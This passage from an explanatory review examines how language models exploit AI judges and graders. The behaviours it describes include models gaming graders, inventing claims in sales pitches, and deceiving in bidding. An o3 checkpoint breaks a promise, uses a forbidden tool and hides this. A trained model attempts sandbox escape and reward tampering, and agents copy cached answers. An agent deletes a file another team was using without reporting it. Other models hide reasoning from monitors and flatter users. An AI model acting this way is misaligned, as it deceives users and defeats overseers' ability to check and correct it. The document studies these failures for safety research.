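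In absolute terms, the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches in a thousand. The 188.6% rise is much larger, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. If we treat the messages as independent, only the increases in numbers that Qwen added to social media posts are clearly too large to be chance. Most of the other changes are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a general tendency, but they are not independent of each other because they share models and baselines.

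Success and dishonesty did not always rise together. After training with text feedback, Llama's social media posts won more contests but contained fewer unsupported numbers. GPT-4o flagged more of Qwen's sales pitches after training, even though their win rate hardly changed.

El and Zou use "disinformation" in a narrower sense than usual. GPT-4o checked whether a message contained any number that was missing from the source. This caught a post that put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. The check would also flag a true number from the model's own knowledge and miss a false claim with no number in it. The sales check covered unfair or deceptive practices, and El and Zou's example is a watch case that the model described as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material.

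El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 20 messages for each check. The labels agreed on 18 of the 20 for four of the checks and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. That sample is too small to show how reliable the labels are for problems this rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest sales pitch in a hundred, those mistakes would make up over 40% of its flags for the untrained Llama model. A test with ten honest examples could easily include none of these mistakes.

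Training with a second audience, described by age, income and similar traits instead of a biography, gave weaker results. The trained models won at least as often on average, and populist language and deceptive sales claims still increased. However, the rate of added numbers in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The untrained models also scored differently in the two sets of tests, even though the audience can't affect a model that hasn't trained on its choices. Qwen's rate of added numbers in social media posts was 1.66% in one set and 2.70% in the other, a larger relative difference than most of the reported training effects.

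El and Zou also tested whether the gain in persuasion carried over to people. In 925 choices about 49 products, people preferred the pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch people will like, but it doesn't show that the winning pitches deceived anyone. The statistical test also treated all 925 choices as independent, although the same people answered many questions.

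### Agents that revise their own sales strategy

Competition can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language model agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based only on the bidders' public statements. A second copy of GPT-4o, which could see each bidder's true abilities and costs, counted the false claims. After a session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its strategy once.

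When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six agents' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the share of their turns that contained deception rose from 36–64% to 48–78%. The agents had made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions before any revision, so the deception did not start with competition.

The results also don't show that the agents won because of deception. When the researchers steered Gemini-2.5-Pro towards honesty, it won every contest. It deceived in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% when it revised its strategy without guidance. But the steered agents still made false claims. Gemini and Kimi-K2 averaged more than five per session, while agents without guidance averaged about 3.7. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as more intense rhetoric, but their measure counts deceptive claims.

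They also argue that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations. They tested this by applying strategies developed in one scenario to nine others. Qwen won in all nine with a strategy steered towards deception and in about six with one steered towards honesty, a difference of only about three.

### From an audience to a training judge

The simulated customers were asked which product they would buy, so one who chose the watch case because of the invented silicone answered correctly. A judge who accepts the same pitch as accurate is wrong. El and Zou therefore show what happens when the reward leaves out truth, which is a different problem from judge hacking. We can't infer from their results how often a judge instructed to check accuracy would reward the same invention.

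The evaluators also lacked information that a training judge might have. The customers never saw the product description, and Ying and colleagues' client never saw the bidders' true abilities. A judge given the source could check each claim against it. Access to the facts may not be enough, though, because Zhou's judge accepted most wrong answers to problems it could have checked.

Many training judges weigh accuracy together with other qualities and usually have to rely on what they already know. When such a judge can't verify a factual claim, it is in much the same position as El and Zou's audience, and an invented detail may make the answer look more helpful. The judges in Yin and colleagues' tests also did worse when wrong answers cited invented studies.

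A direct test would train the same model on the same product descriptions with two judges. One would choose the pitch it would buy from, and the other would see the description and choose the more accurate pitch. If invented details increased only under the first judge, changing the question and giving the judge the description would largely solve the problem. If they increased under both, the judge's errors would also matter.

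## Whether trained models act on beliefs about their grader

A policy can exploit a judge without any concept of a judge. The policies that learned to write "Certainly" or cite invented rules may have done so only because such answers scored well. A reward-seeking policy instead works out what the grader rewards and does that. If the grader changed, it would switch to whatever it believed the new grader rewarded, while a policy with a fixed habit would keep the habit.

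A reward-seeking model and a model that pursues the task behave alike as long as the grader scores answers correctly. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make a model believe that the grader rewards one thing and the user or developer wants another.

Stating the conflict in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise it as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, includes an example in which GPT-5.5 noticed such a test and wrote its code in the style attributed to users. The model may have done this out of loyalty to users, or because it thought the real grader was checking for loyalty.

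### Planting opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues put the conflict into training data instead. They use synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and papers that treat some claim as true. They first describe a world in which, for example, OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher marks for list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. A language model then extracts the facts from this description and expands them into about 4,600 documents. None of the documents shows an AI model acting on the grader's preference, because the model being trained might then copy that behavior.

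Planting a single belief gave misleading results. In early trials, the researchers fine-tuned a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership on documents in which EU law favours comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model might adopt the grader's preference because it infers that users share it.

The final method therefore gives the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the measure is:

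grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the rival wants them

The gap is zero if the model ignores both authorities or gives them equal weight, positive if it gives the grader more weight, and negative if it gives the rival more. When averaging over many tasks, Højmark and colleagues use the difference in log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% cannot move much further in that direction. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about as large as one from 90% to 96%.

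They tested comprehensions against loops, single against double quotation marks, and code that catches errors against code that stops at an error. They chose these features because none has a correct answer. The rival was users of AI coding tools in general, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU regulation, which served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please the leadership. On short Python problems, each version sided with its own target. The grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 percentage points in favour of the grader over users. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already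 favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. It still favoured the grader less than the original model did. A change in the gap after training therefore seems more trustworthy than the direction of the gap in a single model.

### Checkpoints from an o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run in the lineage of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant only to improve capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment used 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference.

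Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over users, the leadership and EU law grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed much less. The growth was clear on the short Python problems and on a task involving a promise. It was smaller and less consistent on a set of programming exercises and on coding tasks combined with a moral dilemma, where some comparisons showed no clear increase.

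Later checkpoints might simply recall the documents better. The small gaps between the other authorities don't rule this out, because a model that gives users and the leadership equal weight would show no gap between them however well it recalled what each wanted. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation, longer reasoning and several others separately, and concluded that none accounts for the growth.

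A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers ran a similar test on honesty. The new documents described situations in which a rule prevents an agent from finishing a task. In one set, the grader rewards finishing by any means and the leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, which it then needs to finish a coding task. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

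| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so the documents in which the grader rewards finishing didn't teach it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, and it followed that belief even though the leadership in the same documents wanted the opposite. If a model keeps its promises in a safety test because it believes the grader rewards honesty, it may stop when it believes the grader wants something else.

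Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty makes a model more honest, regardless of who the text says wants honesty. Comparing the two copies removes much of this effect, since both were trained on such text. The gap between copies was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

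In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which an admission of failure would not pass. It made the promise, used the forbidden tool and didn't tell the user.

### Models that had learned to hack

If learning to cheat makes a model generally more attentive to its grader, models trained to reward-hack should have larger gaps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two such models. During reinforcement learning, both had learned to edit the files that test their code instead of solving the problems.

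The gap on comprehensions, averaged over the three rivals, was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The larger rise for gpt-oss-120b matches Redwood's impression that it had developed a stronger tendency to hack. The planted documents never mentioned test files, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit test files.

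The figures of 33 and 86 come from one style feature on one set of short problems. The gap also grew for the other two features on those problems, and in most comparisons on the other tasks. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise task, where the estimates were too uncertain to show much.

### Weaknesses of the belief test

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The grader in the documents also scored code automatically. A model trained against a judge of essays or medical advice may learn less about its grader, because a judge's preferences are harder to infer than the result of a unit test.

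Fine-tuning on documents can change more than the intended belief. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents which merely discuss a model's tendency to hack can make it hack more or less often. Such a general effect should mostly cancel out when two copies are trained on documents about the same subject, unless the documents about the grader are more believable than those about its rival. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a difference can't explain the growth across checkpoints, since every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. That is persuasive unless later checkpoints also became more sensitive to the difference.

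A planted belief may also be too weak to affect behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then trained on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned on a narrow task spreads to unrelated ones. Højmark and colleagues' models could recall the planted claims when asked but often failed to use them in complex tasks.

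If a model doesn't use either planted belief, its two copies will behave the same way however strongly it seeks reward, so the comparison is more likely to miss reward-seeking than to find it where there is none. Højmark and colleagues needed many revisions of their documents and training method to get reliable results, and they warn that a small gap between the copies of a new model could mean that the method failed. More capable models may also detect that the beliefs were planted.

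### Behaviour, stated reasoning and motives

A belief test doesn't require the model to mention its grader, and what a model writes in its reasoning can be a poor guide to what it does. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained such an action without explicit reasoning about the grader. A model may also discuss its grader at length and then do what the user asked.

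Neither kind of evidence shows what a model ultimately wants. The late checkpoint's promise-keeping depended on a belief about the grader, but the model might have sought approval as its final aim or as a way to avoid further changes to its weights. It might also have learned that doing what graders reward is part of being a good assistant. These motives could lead to different behaviour once no grader could affect the model, a condition the experiments didn't include.

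Højmark and colleagues also treat a model's reward-seeking as something that can vary by type of task. A model's beliefs about its grader could strongly influence how it writes code but hardly affect how it behaves in conversation.

### A model taught what reward models like

Anthropic had deliberately built a reward-seeking model a year earlier, for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and marking down answers that advise people to see a doctor. They trained a Claude model on documents describing all 52 errors, then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make it exploit 47 of them. They removed training examples in which any of the other five could apply.

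The model also began exploiting the five errors it had not been trained to exploit. After only reading the documents, it had exploited the errors about as rarely as an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Its exploitation of those five rose only once it learned to exploit the others. Training on particular errors had apparently taught it the more general rule of doing whatever it believed reward models liked.

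Marks and colleagues confirmed this with errors that appeared in neither the documents nor the training. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models love code blocks, and asked about a different article. The model tended to put a needless code block in its answer. It did this more often when an article attributed the preference to reward models than when it attributed a preference to something else, so the model wasn't just copying what it had read.

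Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and replaced the later training stages with DPO. They sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many of the invented errors each answer exploited, and paired the highest-scoring answers with the lowest-scoring ones. The model again learned to exploit errors that this training had left out. When the researchers trained it only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it didn't generalise to the left-out errors. One possible reason is that a pair shows the model what separates a high-scoring answer from a low-scoring one, which a good example alone doesn't. If so, training on comparisons could be particularly good at teaching a model what its judge rewards.

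The replication also shows that a model's own explanations of its behavior prove little. After the DPO stage, the model often said that its odd habits came from errors in reward models. Once the researchers trained it not to admit this, it almost never did so under questioning, but it exploited the errors as often as before.

They also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was active both when the model processed the documents about reward models and when it recommended films, used pointless decimal places or exploited other unrelated errors. This suggests a shared mechanism, but the feature also responds to ordinary text about chemistry and technology. Its activity alone doesn't prove that it causes the behaviour.

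These models show that training on specific cases can produce a general tendency to please the grader, even in answers as ordinary as recipes. They don't show how often normal training has this effect, because the researchers supplied the beliefs, rewarded the model for acting on them and trained it to hide this. In a normal run, a policy would have to learn about its judge from the rewards or from its pretraining data. The o3 experiment is better evidence about normal training because its checkpoints came from a real training run, although the researchers planted the beliefs they used to test them.

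### A model trained on flawed environments

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a model trained with accidentally flawed rewards. Its researchers collected 80 real training environments (tasks packaged with the programs that score them) in which models had cheated or could have cheated. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that a model deliberately trained on them later tried to escape a simulated sandbox, attack internal and outside systems, and alter its own reward function. The model hadn't shown comparable behaviour before this training. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) describes it as an Opus-class model and reports that Anthropic's production models didn't misbehave in the same tests.

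The misconduct seems to have depended heavily on the setting. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2026), Qi and colleagues found that the model, which they nicknamed Hacker Opus, behaved no worse than the regular Opus on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape to the open internet when urged to. The researchers could get it to do these things by telling it that a grader would score it and placing a clearly visible grader in its environment. The blog gives no rates, so it's hard to judge how large the difference was.

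This result is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the promise test. Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed the grader would reward, whereas making a grader visible changes whether the situation looks like a graded task. Hacker Opus may have inferred that the grader would reward misconduct, or it may have learned to cheat whenever a task resembled its training, without considering what the grader would reward. Showing it a grader that clearly rewards refusing could help distinguish these explanations. A reward-seeking model should then refuse, while a model that had learned to cheat in graded settings would probably keep cheating.

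Astral Codex Ten also reports two views on why such behaviour might stay within graded tasks. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, from multi-step plans, and suspects that only reflexes carry over to everyday use. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes between kinds of grader. As the blog understands his view, models can hack an automated test but can only flatter or manipulate a grader that applies a loose rubric, and they treat people more like the rubric grader.

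If Schulman is right, training against language-model judges may affect ordinary users more than training against unit tests does, though in subtler ways. His account would fit earlier experiments in which policies learned habits from judges, such as praising their own answers. But neither view rests on a controlled experiment. To test Schulman's view, researchers could train one copy of a model against exploitable unit tests and another against an exploitable judge, then compare how each treats people when it sees no sign of a grader.

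## What has been seen in working systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments designed to test whether a policy would exploit its judge. Developers also run into judge hacking while building something else. Published reports of these cases cover only what someone noticed and chose to describe, so they show that judge hacking happens but give little evidence of how often.

### One training run in a sweep of sixteen

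The clearest accidental case comes from Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*. Su was looking for a mixture of rewards that would teach a model to decline unanswerable questions without losing its other skills, and trained each of four models on four mixtures with GRPO. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with GPT-4o as the judge. After about 400 uneventful steps, GPT-4o's approval rate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions used only for testing, rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. The other fifteen runs looked normal.

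The model hadn't learned the facts. At the end of training, Su searched its answers to 150 SimpleQA questions for the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o had marked 31.3% of the answers correct, up from 5.3% before training, but only 6.7% contained either, down from 8.0%. Of the 47 answers marked correct, about 40 contained neither. Su doesn't explain why approval in this sample is so far below the 95% on the training curve. The 31.3% figure is safer to use because those answers were also checked against the references.

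Su's judge, GPT-4o, had the correct answer to every question, long grading instructions and worked examples. The policy still found an exploit on its own after about 400 steps. Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited only planted patterns, but their runs without planted patterns stopped at 300 steps, which may have been too early for an exploit to appear.

The policy exploited the judge through the layout of its answers. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headers and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 22% and 13% in any other run. Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five more times, and it approved between 32% and 34% each time, so chance variation in the verdicts can't explain the score.

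Su tested whether layout alone could improve an answer's grade by having GPT-4o, and then GPT-5, add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content. GPT-4o then graded the new versions.

| Qwen3-4B | Test | Original answers | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| After HotpotQA-only training | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
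| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| After HotpotQA-only training | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Approval of the untrained model's answers rose by 7 to 15 points. The trained policy gained nothing in three of its four tests, as one would expect if it already used the layout that GPT-4o favoured. The 10-point rise in the fourth test doesn't fit that explanation. The gains may also have come from GPT-4o and GPT-5 correcting some answers while reformatting them, since they can supply many facts that a 4-billion-parameter model can't. Su doesn't report whether the reformatted answers still lacked the reference.

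Four of the sixteen runs used only mathematics problems, with rewards from a checking program. An AI judge supplied the rewards in the other twelve, and one of those went wrong. Su then switched to a five-line prompt for judging only whether two answers mean the same thing, and reports no hacking in many later runs. If each run with the old judge had a one-in-twelve chance of going wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance of 35 clean runs in a row. Without the number of later runs, it's hard to tell how much the new prompt helped.

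### Prompts that adopt the judge's vocabulary

A system can learn to please a judge even when no model's weights change. In automatic prompt optimisation, one language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions that another model follows, and the system keeps the version that scores best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract analysis, compliance review and code quality ratings.

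In the compliance work, an agent had to find faulty clauses and explain their faults, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain terms heavily. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at identifying defects.

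The size of that jump is uncertain. Wahi's compliance suites contain at most 19 cases each, and no single number of cases up to 19 can produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases. The cause is easier to establish than in a trained model, because anyone can read the preamble. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi notes that an exploit saved in a shared prompt can affect every later answer, but that developers can inspect the text and restore an earlier version. They may still not foresee how a small edit will change the model's behaviour.

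Wahi used a similar loop to improve a judge that rated code repositories from 1 to 5. The judge gave exactly the same rating as human engineers on 12 of the 15 repositories used for tuning (80%). It matched the reference ratings on 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%), which leaves 16 matches among the 39 repositories outside the tuning set (41%).

Overfitting to the tuning set probably explains part of the drop, but the source of the ratings also changed. Engineers rated only the first 15 repositories. A model calibrated on their ratings labelled the other 39, so the 51.9% mostly measures agreement with another model.

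Some of the judge's mistakes were serious. It gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained hard-coded production credentials and silently discarded every error, and it praised the library's error handling as defensive. It also rated a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service leaked memory until it crashed and a human expert rated its robustness 1. A system trained against this judge could earn high ratings for tidy code that fails in use.

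Other failures in the same systems had little to do with the judge's opinions. Agents with access to files found the expected answers in cached results and copied them. They scored 100% on a contract suite of 47 cases, compared with 68.1% when Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools. One of the cases was accidentally impossible to solve, so the agents' passing it showed that they had copied the answer.

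In an early prototype, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's replies, so it silently entered a rating of 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer on average to the human ratings than the judge's scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the placeholder. A developer who saw only the falling error would have concluded that the judge had improved.

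Wahi's account is useful because the loops ran on commercial work, but it comes from one engineer, who used mostly small test suites and reported pass rates from single runs. All the models belonged to one proprietary family, so other models may fail differently.

### Judges that rank the systems they helped to build

GPT-4o both supplied the rewards in Su's run and graded the test, so the test score rose along with the reward. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* explains how such circular evaluation can spread through a whole field, using the example of systems that search for documents and write answers from them. A language model may judge these systems for a public leaderboard. Developers can also use the same kind of judge inside their systems to reorder search results, filter training data or provide a training signal.

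The problem develops gradually. Researchers first check that the judge agrees with people about the systems that exist at the time. Many developers then add the judge's signal to their systems because they find that it improves them. The leaderboard now compares systems designed around the judge, which the original check didn't include. A high rank may mean that a system serves people well or that it imitates the judge closely.

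In an extreme case, researchers could define the relevant documents for a query as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score even if people found its results poor.

The article doesn't argue against using judges as components. When developers used a language model judge to rerank real competition entries, human assessors also rated the results as better. A higher leaderboard score may therefore reflect both a real improvement and a growing resemblance to the judge, and the score can't separate the two.

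Switching the leaderboard to several judges, or to a judge from another family, helps only until developers build those judges into their systems. The article argues that human judgement is the one thing developers can't embed, which is true of people's verdicts on answers nobody has written yet. But developers have long trained reward models to predict human verdicts, and Wen and colleagues' policies became better at misleading evaluators whose verdicts weren't used in their training. Fresh human ratings provide an independent check, but they can also be wrong.

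### What developers disclose about their judges

Developers rarely publish how far judges' scores differ from actual task performance in their own training runs, and they often say little about the judges. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists grading during reinforcement learning among the areas where the company made alignment improvements. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also changed the pre-training data, so this result can't show how much of the reduction came from better grading.

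Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 gives more detail. For tasks without a checkable answer, K2 writes several responses and then acts as the critic of its own responses, comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. To keep the critic from drifting, Moonshot keeps training it on tasks with verifiable answers. The rubrics forbid responses from opening with praise for the user or explaining why they are good, which would rule out some of the self-praise that policies learned in earlier experiments. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous.

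A description like this tells readers which weaknesses the developers anticipated, but not whether the critic's approval stayed in line with quality during training.

### Judges that saw the model's private reasoning

OpenAI has also disclosed that it mistakenly let judges used in training see models' chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If a judge sees a plan to cheat and lowers the reward, the policy may stop cheating, or it may only stop writing the plan down. Developers therefore try to hide the chain of thought from these judges.

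OpenAI built a system to detect when judges were mistakenly shown a model's reasoning, and found cases in its earlier training runs. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected judge scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

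Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a response to that earlier mistake, had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning out of training. The scan later proved this wrong, which suggests that it is hard to know what a judge has been rewarding, even from inside the company.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. Letting the judges see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave. A measure of monitorability (how well a reader can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning) also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

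Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have raised. The remaining doubt is about effects too small to measure. The reviewer guesses that two judges with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time even if neither saw the reasoning, so an additional 1% of changed verdicts could easily go unnoticed. If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens (also a guess), 10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens would still have been under pressure to produce reasoning the judge favored.

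Such pressure might remove only a rare kind of statement. If the policy mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the judge lowered the reward only in those, that would be about 15 in every million attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed this or other worrying admissions.

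OpenAI also ran experiments that rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding confident. All but one involved more affected samples than the training of any released model, and the properties didn't change much in the amounts tested. This is good evidence about those properties, but rare admissions may respond to training at a different speed, and the reviewer asked for experiments aimed at them.

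The reviewer also wanted to know how much the average reward differed between judges that saw the reasoning and judges that didn't, compared with the normal spread of rewards. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but its post didn't give this number or the total amount of reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate how much pressure the judges applied.

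### Reasoning about graders

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that some agents write explicitly in their reasoning about fooling the grader. Sometimes they mention an instruction not to cheat and then cheat anyway. In one benchmark the survey cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale for the exploit.

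Many of these agents were exploiting automated tests, so the survey is only indirect evidence about language model judges. Reasoning of this kind also can't show whether a belief about the grader caused the behaviour, so the contrastive belief tests changed the belief itself. But such reasoning can affect what developers learn from their evaluations. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

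### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of a deployed model becoming too eager to please involved ratings from people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In a follow-up post, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't publish results from a comparison run with only the user ratings removed, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

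This isn't judge hacking, because no AI judge had to make a mistake. As with El and Zou's simulated customers, the users may really have liked the answers they rewarded.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the update's sycophancy, for reasons that would also matter with an AI judge. The standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. The trial measured users' approval, which the new reward had also trained the model to increase, so it was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of the wrong thing.

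### Published rates of cheating

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has published reward hacking rates for 20 commercial and open-weight models working as agents on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0% in a report dated 18 November 2026.

Gray Swan (2026) announced the tracker in December and gave rates of 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, which it described as the lowest. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the other Google model are almost 55 points apart, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how it behaves.

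Small differences are hard to interpret because each rate is an average over only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, as would a model that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario. The gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore come from a single scenario, but the models with rates above 50% must each have cheated in at least 13.

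The test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) covers many kinds of gaps in evaluation, including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. Without needing to persuade an AI judge, it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

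A model with a low rate on this test might still write convincing wrong answers, and a high rate doesn't mean its developers trained it against a poor judge. Estimating how often training produces judge hacking would require developers to report judge approval and accuracy for the same answers across many runs, including those where nothing went wrong. Su's sweep comes closest, but it covers only twelve runs with an AI judge, all on models of 4 to 9 billion parameters.

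## Which remedies have been tested, and how well they worked

When a policy exploits its judge, the developer can look for a better judge, such as one that reasons before it scores, or keep training the judge, as meta-rewarding does. Researchers have also tried remedies that keep the existing judge: giving it a critic's comments, having it answer the question first, adding more judges, or restricting how the policy changes.

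### Debate

Debate training adds a critic that earns reward when the judge rejects the policy's answer. Kenton and colleagues had one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model play both the author, Alice, and the critic, Bob, on problems similar to those in the AIME competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model judged a stronger one for most of training.

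For each training example, the software picks one turn at random, either Alice's solution or Bob's critique. It samples several versions of that turn, continues the exchange from each one to a verdict, and updates the model on that turn only. About half the examples therefore train the model to solve problems, and the other half train it to criticise solutions.

| Reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
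|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.7263 |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 0.7474 |
| Answer key | 1 | 0.7730 |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) ÷ (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 ÷ 0.0467 ≈ 45%

This percentage is sensitive to small errors because it is the ratio of two small differences. The answer-key figure comes from a single run, and if its true peak were 0.7585, the lower end of the reported interval, debate would have recovered 66%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak of the two judge-based methods. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

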